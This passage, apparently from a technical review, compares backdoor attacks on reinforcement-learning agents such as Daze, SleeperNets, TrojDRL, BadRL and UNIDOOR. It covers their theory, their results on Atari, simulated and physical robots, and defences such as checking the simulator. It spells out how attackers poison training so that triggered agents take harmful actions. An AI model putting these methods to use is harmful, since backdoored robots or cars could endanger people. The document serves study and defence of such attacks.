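|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Any | The agent's action | Triggered with probability β, otherwise ordinary |
| Triggered | Target action | An action the policy would choose in the same state without the trigger | Ordinary |
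| Triggered | Any other | A random action | Dazed |
| Dazed | Any | A random action | Dazed with probability p, otherwise ordinary |

The reward is always the original task's reward for the action actually taken. The practical attack can't query the policy, so it removes the trigger and lets the agent choose again, which uses one step. It also randomises a fixed number of steps instead of letting the number vary randomly.

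Rathbun and colleagues prove two theorems about the idealised task:

- A policy that is optimal in the poisoned task always takes the target action in triggered states.
- A policy that is optimal in the poisoned task is also optimal in the ordinary states of the original task.

To see why, let V\*(s) be the highest expected return any policy can earn from an ordinary state s. In the triggered version of s, play continues as normal after the target action, so that action is worth V\*(s) to an agent that plays optimally. Any other action makes the next move random, so it is worth at most the average of the Q-values in s, and further random moves can only lower its value. If at least one action in s is worse than the best one, this average is below V\*(s), so the target action is optimal in the triggered state.

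An optimal policy therefore never enters a dazed state. For that policy, the poisoned task is the original task with a harmless pattern on some screens, so the policy must play the original task as well as possible. Rathbun and colleagues reach the same conclusions with a longer argument that compares the poisoned task with one that has the same markings but always leaves the agent in control.

The argument works if every state has at least one action worse than the best, but their assumption, as printed, is stronger. It requires that, for every unreasonable policy, a single reasonable policy is strictly better in every state. However, a policy may be flawed in one state and optimal in other states that never lead there. No policy can do better in those other states, so few tasks meet the condition exactly.

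### The Start problem again

In ordinary Start, action a is worth 99 when γ is 0.99, and the target action is worth nothing. With Daze, the two choices in triggered Start are worth:

- **Target action:** about 99. The simulator doesn't end the episode, and the agent goes on to choose a from ordinary Start. (The extra step reduces this slightly in the practical version, to 0.99 × 99 = 98.01.)
- **Action a:** 49.5. The simulator picks one of the two actions at random, so half the time the agent reaches Prosper and earns 99, and half the time the episode ends with 0.

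The target action's value is higher by about 49.5, although every reward is still 0 or 1. The gap also adjusts to the task without tuning. The two choices are worth 9 and 4.5 at γ = 0.9, and 999 and 499.5 at γ = 0.999.

The gap depends on how well the agent already plays, though, so the incentive to obey the trigger appears only as the agent learns the task. If the policy chooses a in ordinary Start with probability q, obeying is worth 99q. For an untrained policy with q = ½, obeying and disobeying are both worth 49.5. At q = 0.9, obeying is worth 89.1.

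### Results on Atari games

The comparison on four Atari games also included Daze and Q-Incept, and SleeperNets and TrojDRL could use rewards of any size. The agents learned with PPO, the trigger was a six-by-six-pixel checkerboard in the corner of the screen, and every attack put it on 0.3% of steps. Daze also randomised some other steps, which the table lists as a share of training alongside the average returns.

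| Game | Daze's attack success | Steps randomised | Return, Daze | Return, Q-Incept | Return, TrojDRL | Return, SleeperNets | Return, clean policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 99.3% | 0.12% | 18,052 | 17,749 | 17,113 | 17,194 | 17,322 |
| Frogger | 99.9% | 0.23% | 480 | 438 | 373 | 477 | 380 |
| Pacman | 99.4% | 0.18% | 592 | 457 | 428 | 525 | 629 |
| Breakout | 97.6% | 0.19% | 466 | 456 | 495 | 490 | 477 |

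Daze's success rates are within about 2.5 percentage points of those of SleeperNets and Q-Incept, which ranged from 99.2% to 100%. Daze's rates are higher than TrojDRL's in every game except Breakout.

The comparison isn't quite equal, because the randomised steps bring Daze's total tampering to up to 0.53% of training. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that higher poisoning rates didn't improve the other attacks and often lowered their returns.

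The small share of randomised steps also shows how quickly the agents learned to obey the trigger. Each ignored trigger leads to about eight random steps, so a share of 0.12% on Q\*bert means the agent ignored roughly one trigger in 20 over the whole run. An agent choosing evenly among the game's six moves would have ignored five in six. On Frogger, the trained agent ignored about one in ten.

The results show that Daze left normal play about as good as a clean agent's. They only weakly support Rathbun and colleagues' claim that Daze greatly outperforms the earlier attacks in benign return, which they suggest may be because the random moves act as robustness training. Daze had the highest average of the four attacks in three games, but it led SleeperNets by only 3 points in Frogger and came third in Breakout. Its standard deviation on Pacman was 169, larger than its lead over any other attack.

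In Atari, the simulator's author also has access to the rewards. Farama Foundation's *Arcade Learning Environment*, the documentation of the standard Atari package, shows that each call to the game returns the reward together with the next screen. Rathbun and colleagues did not use the rewards because their experiment tests whether Daze can work without them, but a real attacker who had tampered with this package could have used them.

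Daze-poisoned policies also transferred to two physical robots, which took the target action when the trigger was in view. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, a wheeled robot did the same in most trials.

### When random play costs little

Daze punishes the agent only as much as random actions harm it. In the Start problem, the agent stays in Prosper whatever it does, so random actions do no harm there, and a trigger that appears there gives the agent no reason to prefer the target action. The practical version could even teach the agent to ignore the trigger, because obeying uses up a step, and the agent loses a point if the victim's code gives no reward for that step.

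The punishment is also weak if only a few of the actions are bad. For example, if Start had 100 actions, of which 99 led to Prosper and only the target action ended the episode, a random choice would be worth 0.99 × 99 = 98.01, the same as obeying in the practical version.

Rathbun and colleagues discuss a milder case, in which an agent chooses between two equally long paths to its destination. A random choice does no harm there, but the agent is likely to reach a state where random actions do matter, so ignoring the trigger is still a mistake. In the idealised task this holds however far away such a state is, since an agent can stay dazed for any number of steps. If the daze lasts a fixed eight steps, ignoring the trigger is a mistake only if the agent reaches such a state within those steps or ends them in a worse position.

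The length of the stretch strongly affects the attack's success. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the attack success rate was 40.3% when ignoring the trigger led to at most a couple of random steps, and 92.4% when the length setting was eight times higher.

Breakout is another likely example. Its forgiving play helped the reward-based attacks but should hinder Daze, because random moves do little harm. Daze had its lowest success rate of the four games on Breakout, though only by about two points. The difference is clearer in preliminary tests on DQN agents. At a 0.3% poisoning rate, Daze reached 96.5% success on Q\*bert but 74.1% on Breakout, with a standard deviation of 17.1 points. Raising the poisoning rate to 1% increased success on Breakout to 90.1%. DQN learns differently from PPO, so the game may not be the whole explanation.

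### What the theorems leave out

Like the SleeperNets theorems, these describe optimal policies without showing that training will reach one. Under Daze, an agent early in training tries every action, including the target action, but gains little by obeying because it still plays badly. Later it would gain a lot, but by then it may seldom try the target action, having learned to avoid it on similar screens. The Atari agents evidently learned to obey in time, but the theorems don't establish whether an agent on a task with many more actions would.

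Daze's signal is also indirect. TrojDRL's agent receives its +1 or −1 on the triggered step itself, whereas Daze's agent has to infer that a wrong action on that step tends to lead to lower rewards later. Some stretches of random actions will turn out well by luck, so the agent needs repeated experience to learn this.

Rewards that depend on the agent's action pose another difficulty, because the theory assumes that the reward for a randomised step reflects the random action. If a tampered physics engine substituted the random action, Half Cheetah's task code would still penalise the motor commands the agent had chosen. The mismatch there is at most 0.6 per step, but it could matter more in a task where the reward depends mostly on the action.

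### A malicious opponent instead of a malicious simulator

*Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor attack on deep reinforcement learning that needs no access to rewards. The attacker publishes a trained opponent for a two-player game, and the victim downloads it to train against. Rathbun and colleagues later described Daze, which also needs no access to rewards, as the first and only attack of this kind.

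Before releasing the opponent, the attacker trains one policy that plays to win, another that loses as quickly as possible, and a detector that infers the victim's last move from what the opponent can see. During the victim's training, the opponent occasionally makes a trigger sequence of moves. If the victim replies with the sequence the attacker wants, the opponent loses on purpose until it has given away a set amount of reward. Otherwise it goes back to playing to win. The victim's rewards rise through legal play, and the attacker never sees or edits them.

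With triggers making up 3% of the training data, the attack success rate peaked at over 90%, and the trigger cut the victim's return by more than 80%. Liu and colleagues reward obedience, whereas Daze punishes disobedience, so their attack doesn't depend on random play lowering the victim's return. However, the attacker must know the game well enough to train those policies, and the attack works only on victims who train with someone else's agent.

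The attack in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* also leaves the reward function unchanged, but it adds a separate training objective that pushes the policy towards the target action on triggered images. This requires control over the victim's learning algorithm, which a simulator's author doesn't have.

### Checking the simulator

MuJoCo has been open source since May 2022, according to Google DeepMind's *Overview*, so a victim can inspect its code, as Rathbun and colleagues recommend. A victim who can't read the code could replay some recorded steps in a second simulator from another supplier. On a randomised step, the recorded action wouldn't lead to the recorded next state in the second simulator. Untampered simulators also differ slightly in how they model collisions and friction, so the victim would have to look for large differences.

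Rathbun and colleagues point out that two existing defences need clean training data, which a victim with a tampered simulator doesn't have. *BehaviorGuard* instead looks for shifts in a finished policy's pattern of actions, which its researchers observed in policies trojaned by TrojDRL and BACKDOORL. A Daze policy's actions also shift sharply when the trigger appears. On the physical intersection task, the triggered robot accelerated forward and almost never turned.

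## Do the attacks work when actions are continuous?

Several attacks have planted trojans in policies with continuous actions, but their designers first had to decide how close an action must be to the attacker's target to count as a success, and find a way to lead the agent towards it. Atari agents choose from a short list of moves, but the robot in Daze's intersection task sets the speed of each of its two wheels to any value from −1 to 1. The simulated robots in MuJoCo similarly set a torque, or turning force, at each joint. Each action is therefore a vector, with one number per motor, and a policy will almost never output the target vector exactly.

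### What counts as success

Rathbun and colleagues count a triggered step as a success if every motor command is within 0.2 of the target. Suppose the target is −1 for all six motors of the Half Cheetah robot. If five commands are at −0.95 and the sixth is at −0.7, the step fails, because the sixth is 0.3 away.

In UNIDOOR, Ma and colleagues require the straight-line distance between the two vectors to be at most 0.05. If each of six commands misses by 0.03, the distance is 0.03 × √6, or about 0.07, which fails this test but would easily pass the 0.2 test. For a continuous version of their malicious-opponent attack, Liu and colleagues require four consecutive actions in which each of five numbers is within 0.01 of the target.

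Other researchers judge an attack by the damage it does, regardless of which action the agent takes. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports how much of its return the agent loses when the trigger appears. *PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that must keep a running safety cost below a limit while they collect reward. The attack succeeds if the trigger pushes the cost over the limit, and it is also meant to keep the return as high as before. For example, a car might still reach its destination but drive through a hazard it would normally avoid.

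### How rarely chance finds the target

For example, if an agent picks each motor command uniformly at random between −1 and 1, each command has a one in ten chance of falling within 0.2 of −1. All the commands have to do so at once, so the probability shrinks tenfold with each additional motor. Rathbun and colleagues trained for 2 million steps and put the trigger on 1% of them, or 20,000 steps.

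| Robot | Motors | Chance of landing within 0.2 of "all −1" | Expected hits in 20,000 triggered steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (an arm that reaches for a point) | 2 | 1 in 100 | 200 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
| Half Cheetah (two legs) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02 |

A bonus that the agent earns only inside this zone would therefore almost never reach Half Cheetah.

Real agents hit the target somewhat more often. PPO usually draws each command from a bell curve, and the code raises any value below −1 to −1. If the curve is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, each command is −0.8 or lower about 21% of the time, and all six are that low at once about once in 11,000 steps. That is still only about two hits in 20,000 steps, and the curve usually narrows as the agent learns.

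Clipping out-of-range actions also makes targets at the edge of the range easier to hit than a calculation assuming evenly distributed actions would suggest, because an action that overshoots the edge is clipped back to the target. Most published attacks use such targets. *TrojanTO* (2025), which studied models trained on stored data, found that the choice of target strongly affects the success rate when actions have many dimensions. Results for "all −1" may therefore not carry over to a target that requires a particular moderate torque at each joint.

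An attacker can get around the exploration problem by rewarding the agent for getting closer to the target action, or by writing that action into the training record. Daze does a version of the first without changing rewards. In continuous tasks, the number of random steps that follow an ignored trigger is eight times the agent's distance from the target, rounded up, so a policy far from the target can still learn which way to move. An agent that misses by 0.1 loses control for one step, one that misses by 1 loses it for eight, and one at the opposite extreme loses it for 16.

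### The MuJoCo comparison

Rathbun and colleagues compared Daze with TrojDRL-C and SleeperNets-C, their own extensions of TrojDRL and SleeperNets. The originals give a bonus when the action exactly matches the target, so the extensions use a reward that depends on the distance from the target. (As printed, the formula gives a higher reward to actions farther away, so it is presumably missing a minus sign.) Rathbun and colleagues left out Q-Incept because it compares the estimated values of every available action, and a continuous task has infinitely many.

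All three attacks put the trigger on 1% of steps. The target action was −1 for every motor, which makes these robots fall over or stop moving. The trigger was an extra number appended to the robot's state, so triggered states never occur naturally, as the theory requires. But this trigger is far easier for a network to detect than a change in a camera image. The table gives averages over five training runs.

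| | Half Cheetah | Hopper | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, Daze | 92.4% | 94.1% | 98.5% |
| Attack success, TrojDRL-C | 20.3% | 25.6% | 65.5% |
| Attack success, SleeperNets-C | 3.3% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| Benign return, Daze | 1,628 | 2,322 | −5.1 |
| Benign return, TrojDRL-C | 604 | 985 | −15.8 |
| Benign return, SleeperNets-C | 1,511 | 1,932 | −5.3 |
| Return of a clean policy | 1,736 | 2,085 | −5.4 |

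(Reacher's rewards are penalties, so a return closer to zero is better.)

Of the three attacks, only Daze planted a reliable trojan. Its policies also kept roughly normal returns, though they dropped 6% on Half Cheetah, which is about one standard deviation. TrojDRL-C's trojans were unreliable, and its policies lost about two thirds of the normal return on Half Cheetah and half on Hopper.

Daze tampered with more steps than the other attacks. Its random steps made up another 2% of training on Half Cheetah, for a total of 3%, but added only 0.3% on Hopper and 0.19% on Reacher.

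The exploration problem can't fully explain why SleeperNets-C failed, since its reward also guides the agent by distance and Reacher has only two motors. Another cause may be that SleeperNets' records contain only the actions of normal play, where full torque in one direction is probably rare for a Reacher arm that has to stop at a point. Results from two further tasks, both simulations of real robots with two-number actions, fit this explanation. In the intersection task, where driving forward is common and the target action is to do so at full speed, SleeperNets-C reached 99.8%, but the average return fell from 238 to 159. In a task where a robot carries a ball on a plate to a table, and the target is to accelerate while turning sharply, it averaged 74.5%, with a standard deviation of 49.4.

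The choice of settings may also have affected the results. Rathbun and colleagues say they chose parameters that maximised each attack's performance, but they list a single reward size, 5, for all five tasks. In their earlier experiments with SleeperNets, the best size ranged from 0.05 to 40 across tasks. The comparison is good evidence that Daze works on continuous actions, but much weaker evidence that reward poisoning doesn't.

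Reward-based attacks also did poorly on a physical TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser rangefinder. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, with 5% of steps poisoned, SleeperNets made the robot carry out the target behaviour in 21.3% of trials, TrojDRL in 34.5% and BadRL in 57.0%. The paper's new attack reached 83.5%. Its proposed explanation is that the attacker controls only the camera image, so a fixed trigger appears alongside rangefinder readings that keep changing. The same problem would arise if the robot chose from a short list of moves.

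### UNIDOOR

Ma and colleagues got much better results from reward poisoning on similar robots. UNIDOOR uses almost the same procedure for discrete and continuous actions. The main difference is the test for a match, which requires the same move in one case and a distance of at most 0.05 in the other. On each poisoned step, the attacker does the following:

1. Add the trigger to the stored state.
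2. On a fixed share of the poisoned steps, replace the stored action with the target action. In continuous tasks, add a little random noise to it.
3. Set the reward to +r if the stored action now matches the target and −r if it doesn't.

The second step addresses the exploration problem because the record contains the target action no matter how rarely the agent takes it. The attacker leaves the agent's own action in the other records so that the agent also sees examples that earn −r.

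The attacker adjusts r during training by comparing running averages of normal performance and attack success with a schedule. On this schedule, the trojan should be in place halfway through training, and normal play should mature at the three-quarter mark. At first, r can only rise, for instance by a small step when normal play is on schedule and the trojan is behind. Once attack success levels off, the attacker narrows r down by repeatedly halving its allowed range. Suppose r is 5 and the allowed range is 1 to 9. If normal performance is below schedule and falling, 5 becomes the new upper limit and r drops to 3. If attack success then slips, 3 becomes the lower limit and r rises to 4.

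Ma and colleagues tested this on six tasks from OpenAI Gym, two games with several agents, and three robots in PyBullet, another physics simulator. They compared their attack with earlier ones using only the earlier attacks' reward rules. TrojDRL's rule gives a reward of ±1, and BadRL's sets the reward to the smallest positive value in the task. The table covers the PyBullet robots and shows normal performance as a percentage of the distance from a low reference score to a high one.

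| Robot | BadRL's rule: normal performance | BadRL's rule: attack success | TrojDRL's rule: normal performance | TrojDRL's rule: attack success | UNIDOOR: normal performance | UNIDOOR: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 98.0% | 11.0% | 44.2% | 99.5% | 81.9% | 84.6% |
| Reacher | 100% | 1.1% | 95.0% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| Half Cheetah | 97.1% | 0.0% | 65.8% | 95.2% | 84.4% | 97.0% |

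BadRL's small reward preserved the robots' normal performance but almost never planted the trojan. TrojDRL's rule planted it every time but spoiled normal performance on two of the three robots. UNIDOOR's adaptive reward was a compromise on those two, but it still reduced normal performance by 15% to 18%, enough for a careful user to notice. It made little difference on Reacher, the third robot.

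TrojDRL's rule scored between 95.2% and 99.5% here, while TrojDRL-C scored between 20.3% and 65.5% under a much looser tolerance. The experiments differ in simulator, trigger and reward formula, so the cause is uncertain. The higher scores may come from rewriting the stored actions, a part of UNIDOOR that Ma and colleagues appear to have kept for every reward rule. TrojDRL-C also forced actions, but it did so during play, so they affected what actually happened to the robot.

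Ma and colleagues also switched off UNIDOOR's components one at a time. When they stopped rewriting actions, attack success fell from 88.8% to 42.1% on the PyBullet robots and from 53.3% to 9.5% on the multi-agent games. It fell only from 85.5% to 84.3% on the Gym tasks, four of which have discrete actions. This is the most direct evidence that agents with continuous actions seldom try the target action on their own.

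Across all 13 combinations of task and learning algorithm, UNIDOOR averaged 85.0% attack success with one trojan, compared with 57.6% for TrojDRL's rule. When the attacker planted several trojans in the same policy, each with its own trigger, UNIDOOR averaged 67.7%. It still did better overall than the fixed rules, but in the single-trojan test on Bipedal Walker, a two-legged robot in Gym, TrojDRL's rule gave a better balance of normal play and attack success.

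The attack requires a lot of tampering. Ma and colleagues tried poisoning from every 16th to every 64th step, or 6.3% to 1.6% of training, and found little difference on the Gym tasks. Widening the target zone didn't reliably help either. They suggest that a wider zone weakens the link between the trigger and the action, since the zone also determines which actions earn the bonus.

### Making the smallest change to the rewards

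In Zhang and colleagues' attack, the attacker first chooses a complete policy for the agent to learn, which behaves normally in ordinary states and takes a harmful action in triggered ones. The attacker then looks for the smallest changes to the rewards that make this the best policy.

The attacker changes the reward for action a in state s by Δ(s, a). It minimises the sum of the squares of these changes while ensuring that, in every state, the action the attacker wants has a Q-value at least ε higher than that of any other action. A larger ε makes the preference for that action stronger but requires more tampering.

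In the Start problem, the target action returns 0 and action a returns 99. With ε at 0.5, the attacker has to raise the target action's return by 99.5 relative to a's. Adding 99.5 to the target action's reward gives a squared change of about 9,900. Adding 49.75 to that reward and subtracting 49.75 from a's has the same effect, but the squares sum to only about 4,950. Minimising squares therefore favours many small changes over a few large ones, and the attacker can also spread the changes over other states.

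The attacker doesn't know the rules of the environment, so two neural networks approximate the solution during training. One estimates the Q-values that the attacker wants the agent to learn. The other learns the reward changes that would produce those Q-values. Each change is the first network's estimate minus the real reward and the discounted value of the next state. The first network then adjusts its estimates to make these changes smaller, with a penalty wherever the Q-value of the attacker's chosen action doesn't exceed the others by at least ε. This nested optimisation is called bi-level.

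Comparing every possible torque is impossible, so Zhang and colleagues allowed eight values per motor. This gives 512 possible actions for Hopper and 262,144 for Walker2D, a two-legged robot with six motors. The trigger was a body angle that a well-trained robot rarely reaches. The results depend on ε:

| ε | Hopper: loss without trigger | Hopper: loss with trigger | Walker2D: loss without trigger | Walker2D: loss with trigger |
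|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 22.64% | 72.08% | 9.02% | 63.78% |
| 0.1 | 23.42% | 68.35% | 3.78% | 60.97% |
| 0.25 | 6.72% | 85.01% | 4.59% | 71.27% |
| 0.5 | 2.18% | 82.31% | 25.57% | 84.87% |
| 2 | 6.14% | 85.57% | 20.56% | 83.76% |
| 4 | 19.36% | 78.50% | 23.91% | 89.16% |

In the headline results, the attacked policies lose 2.18% of their return on Hopper and 4.59% on Walker2D without the trigger, and 82.31% and 71.27% with it. These results use different values of ε, 0.5 for Hopper and 0.25 for Walker2D. At ε = 0.5, the Walker2D policy loses a quarter of its return even without the trigger. The losses don't rise or fall steadily with ε, which suggests that some of the variation comes from chance differences between training runs.

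The choice of trigger may explain some of the normal losses, because a robot can sometimes bend to the trigger angle by itself, and the trojan would then make it fall.

Zhang and colleagues measured the size of the tampering only on CartPole, a task with two possible actions in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. Their method and three simpler ones all planted a working trojan. In triggered states, the tampering averaged 1.64 for their method and between 4.0 and 10.0 for the others. Over all states, the gap was smaller, with 1.58 for their method and 1.75 for the closest of the others. Zhang and colleagues describe the attacker as having no prior knowledge of the environment, but the attacker must first train a normal policy on the task to specify the policy they want.

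### One action or a whole policy?

Zhang and colleagues define their attack in terms of a policy, but their experiments use one fixed harmful action per task, such as −1 for all of Walker2D's motors. They acknowledge that falling over is relatively easy to teach, and leave more structured goals, such as redirecting the agent to another task, for future work.

Action-level and policy-level trojans let an attacker do different things after training. Ma and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. A policy-level trigger could change its destination from a school to a hospital, whatever route it takes, but the attacker would have to retrain the car to send it somewhere else. An action-level trigger could make the car turn sharply at a moment the attacker chooses, so the attacker could send it to different places by showing triggers at different moments. To do this, the attacker has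 to be present and work out what each action will do at each moment.

In continuous control, a single forced action often does little harm. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a paper on defences, reports that trojaned agents usually need at least 10 consecutive malicious steps to fail in MuJoCo contests, and at least seven in Atari games. An attacker with an action-level trojan therefore has to keep the trigger visible. When Ma and colleagues did this on Bipedal Walker, the score fell from 217 to about −117, roughly the score from random actions.

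They also argue that policy-level trojans require control over the victim's training and a network with memory, but memory is necessary only if the behaviour has to continue without the trigger. Guo and colleagues define a policy that switches to unsafe driving on each step where the trigger appears, which a network without memory can do. Their method does need control over training, because it changes the learning objective to move the policy's actions in triggered states towards those of an unsafe reference policy and away from those of a safe one.

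### Off-policy algorithms

Off-policy algorithms such as DDPG and its successor TD3 reuse old steps, as DQN does, but they can output continuous actions. There is less evidence about attacks on them than on PPO.

Ma and colleagues attacked DDPG agents in two multi-agent games. With one trojan, UNIDOOR's success rate was 78.2% in the first game and 97.6% in the second, while the rate for TrojDRL's reward rule was below 3% in both. With two trojans, UNIDOOR's success rates fell to 49.0% and 4.9%. Against MADDPG, a version of DDPG that trains several agents together, UNIDOOR's success rates with one trojan were 62.3% and 65.4%.

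Rathbun and colleagues found Daze more effective against TD3 than against PPO, with success rates of 99.5% on Half Cheetah, 99.9% on Hopper and 100% on Reacher. They suspect this is because TD3 learns from its estimate of the next state's value. Once it has learned that the states with random actions are bad, it immediately lowers its estimate of any action that leads to them, whereas PPO has to infer this from noisy reward totals. Another possible reason is that the TD3 agents were better at the task. A clean TD3 agent earned 14,352 on Half Cheetah, eight times as much as a clean PPO agent, so it had more reward to lose from random actions.

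The attack did not affect normal play on Half Cheetah and Reacher. On Hopper, the reported return and standard deviation of the clean TD3 policy are identical to those for PPO, probably because of a copying error. Rathbun and colleagues tested no other attack on TD3.

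## Which states and time steps are worth poisoning?

The simplest rules treat all steps alike. TrojDRL's attacker poisons one step in every 4,000, and the SleeperNets attacker picks steps uniformly at random from each finished episode. Both therefore poison many steps where the agent's choice hardly matters. If standing still in Breakout lost a life on 5% of screens, for example, only about 1,000 of TrojDRL's 20,000 poisoned steps would fall on those screens.

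Which states are worth poisoning depends on the attacker's goal. In BadRL, Cui and colleagues want the triggered agent to earn as little reward as possible, so they require the target action only in selected states where it does harm. The SleeperNets attacker wants the target action in every state, so the agent also has to see the trigger in states where that action is harmless.

### How BadRL ranks states

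Before the victim's training starts, BadRL's attacker uses a simulator of the task to estimate Q\*, the expected return of each action if the agent plays as well as possible afterwards. The attack value of a state s is the return that the target action a⁺ would cost there:

V_A(s) = Q\*(s, best action) − Q\*(s, a⁺)

In the Start problem, the attack value is 99 − 0 = 99 at Start and 0 at Prosper, because every action at Prosper has the same result.

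Cui and colleagues give the example of a Breakout agent that should move right but stays still. If the ball is far away, the attack value is small because the agent can still catch it by moving right on the next few steps. But if the ball is about to land, the attack value is large because the agent loses a life if it stays still for even one step.

At each training step, the attacker does the following:

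1. Check that the share of steps poisoned so far is below the budget.
2. Find the best action in the current state. Continue only if it is a particular "source action" chosen in advance, such as "move right".
3. Compute the attack value and add it to a list of all the values recorded so far.
4. Add the trigger if the new value is in the top k% of the list.
5. Force either the target action or some other action, and set the reward to the task's smallest positive reward for the target action or to minus that amount for the other.

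(In the weak version, the attacker does not change the agent's action.) The attacker needs the list because BadRL is an inner-loop attack, so the attacker can only compare the current state with earlier ones.

With a budget of 0.003%, the check in step 1 makes the attacker wait until about time step 33,334 before poisoning a second time step, so the poisoning is spread over the run much as in TrojDRL. But the paper's text describes only a halt once the whole budget is used, which would let the attacker use it all early. The difference could matter, because TrojDRL failed on Breakout when its poisoned time steps were all in one part of training.

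### What BadRL achieved

Cui and colleagues poisoned 0.003% of training steps in Pong and Breakout and 0.002% in Q\*bert and Space Invaders. In an 80-million-step run like TrojDRL's, 0.003% is 2,400 steps, whereas TrojDRL originally poisoned 20,000 (0.025%).

They also ran TrojDRL at the same low rates as BadRL:

| Game | Attack success, BadRL | Attack success, TrojDRL | Return lost with trigger, BadRL | Return lost with trigger, TrojDRL | Test states triggered, BadRL | Test states triggered, TrojDRL |
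|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 99.4% | 100% | 87.8% | 4.7% | 12.5% |
| Breakout | 100% | 26.8% | 84.9% | 3.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Q\*bert | 100% | 35.3% | 75.9% | 5.4% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Space Invaders | 100% | 15.9% | 76.1% | 32.6% | 4.9% | 8.6% |

Without the trigger, BadRL's policies kept between 93.9% and 100% of a clean policy's return.

Some of the difference in damage comes from how the researchers showed the trigger after training. BadRL's attacker waited for states with high attack values, while TrojDRL's attacker showed the trigger in consecutive states until it had appeared in twice as many states as in BadRL's test or the game ended. An attacker with a Q-network could also time the trigger well against a policy trojaned by TrojDRL.

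BadRL's low poisoning rate also depended on its trigger, which the attacker tunes to the victim's network. When Cui and colleagues replaced this trigger with a hand-made one on Breakout, but still selected states by attack value and forced actions, the success rate at 0.003% poisoning fell from 100% to 4.0%. TrojDRL, which poisons evenly spaced steps and uses its own hand-made patch, reached 26.8% at that rate. Cui and colleagues didn't test the tuned trigger with random steps, which would show how much the selection adds. They credit BadRL's effectiveness largely to the choice of when to attack, but this ablation suggests that the trigger mattered more.

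Poisoning more steps damaged normal play. At 0.3% of steps, the BadRL policy kept only 23.6% of a clean policy's return on Breakout, although SleeperNets and Q-Incept later kept roughly normal returns on Atari games at that rate. A likely reason is that BadRL forces wrong moves when they reduce the return most. Its weak version, which doesn't force moves, kept 52.5%, so forced moves can explain only part of the loss.

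### The rerun with a hand-made trigger

In the SleeperNets paper, Rathbun and colleagues tested BadRL with the same simple triggers that they used for the other attacks, such as a checkerboard in the corner of the screen. Tuning a trigger requires access to the gradients of the victim's network, which their attacker doesn't have, and an attacker who had it could tune the trigger for any of the attacks. They tried two sizes of poisoned reward on each task:

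| Task | Poisoning budget | BadRL, smaller reward | BadRL, larger reward | TrojDRL, smaller reward | TrojDRL, larger reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.03% | 40.8% | 99.3% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Q\*bert | 0.03% | 15.1% | 47.2% | 88.2% | 98.4% |
| Bitcoin trading | 0.005% | 24.5% | 38.8% | 93.3% | 97.5% |
| Safety Car | 0.5% | 60.9% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 86.7% |
| Car Racing | 0.5% | 44.1% | 23.0% | 18.1% | 73.0% |
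| Highway Merge | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 17.3% | 57.2% |

The figures are attack success rates. BadRL's rates vary widely between runs, with standard deviations above 40 percentage points on Bitcoin trading and Car Racing at its best settings.

On Highway Merge, the attacker poisoned too few states. Rathbun and colleagues explain that very few states there have a high attack value, so BadRL used only a small part of its budget. Larger rewards didn't help, as success stayed between 0.1% and 0.2% for every reward size from 10 to 50. Larger budgets did, but success was still only 10.9% with a budget of 2.5% and 37.4% with 5%. (The table with these figures appears to swap the rows for BadRL and TrojDRL, judging by the text and the other results.)

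Poor coverage also makes BadRL look worse in this test than in the original one. Rathbun and colleagues add the trigger to every observation in an ordinary episode, including many unlike those BadRL poisons. Cui and colleagues count only the states the attacker chose to trigger. A policy that obeys the trigger only in high-stakes states would score 100% in the original test and much less in this one.

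The budget probably doesn't explain BadRL's weak result on Q\*bert. It was 0.03%, 15 times the rate Cui and colleagues had used, and BadRL used nearly all of it. The hand-made trigger alone doesn't explain the result either, because TrojDRL reached 98.4% with the same checkerboard. On Breakout, the two groups' results with hand-made triggers at 0.03% are similar, with 93.3% for Cui and colleagues and 99.3% in the rerun.

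Another likely cause is that the target action is hardest to teach in high-stakes states. As in the Start problem, a fixed reward has to outweigh the future return lost by taking the target action. If both actions normally earn the same immediate reward, that loss is the attack value. BadRL's attacker therefore chooses the states where a fixed reward is least likely to be enough, so it poisons Start and ignores Prosper.

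The Atari results fit this explanation. With a reward of 1, BadRL's success was far below TrojDRL's on both games. Raising the reward to 5 closed the gap on Breakout and narrowed it on Q\*bert. A competent agent will also rarely try the target action in such states unless the attacker forces it.

BadRL did better on a physical robot. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, it was the most successful against PPO of the three earlier attacks. Against TRPO, a related algorithm, it reached 46.5%, compared with 43.9% for TrojDRL and 11.9% for SleeperNets.

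### Rules that use the learner's own estimates

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* introduces an attack that ranks the steps in each batch by the absolute value of their advantage and poisons the top 5%, or 102 steps in a batch of 2,048. PPO already estimates these advantages, so the attacker doesn't need a Q-network trained in advance.

This ranking differs from BadRL's because the advantage depends on the current policy and on the action the agent took. Suppose an untrained agent in Start chooses each action half the time. The value of Start is then 49.5, and the advantages are +49.5 and −49.5, so Start ranks high whichever action the agent takes. Once the agent always moves to Prosper, the value is 99 and the advantage of that move is 0, so Start drops out of the ranking, even though its attack value is 99 under both policies.

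Replacing this rule with random choice lowered attack success on the robot from 83.5% to 51.6%. The robot's success rate at its normal task hardly changed, at 89.1% with the rule and 90.2% without it. Poisoning 10% of steps raised attack success to 88.7%. Poisoning 15% raised it only to 89.4%, while normal success dropped to 81.6%.

This is the most direct evidence that selection helps, because only the selection rule changed. The paper attributes the benefit to steps with large advantages having more influence on the policy. However, the attack trains the policy on triggered images with a separate objective that doesn't use the advantage, so the benefit may instead come from the kinds of scenes the rule picks, such as those near obstacles.

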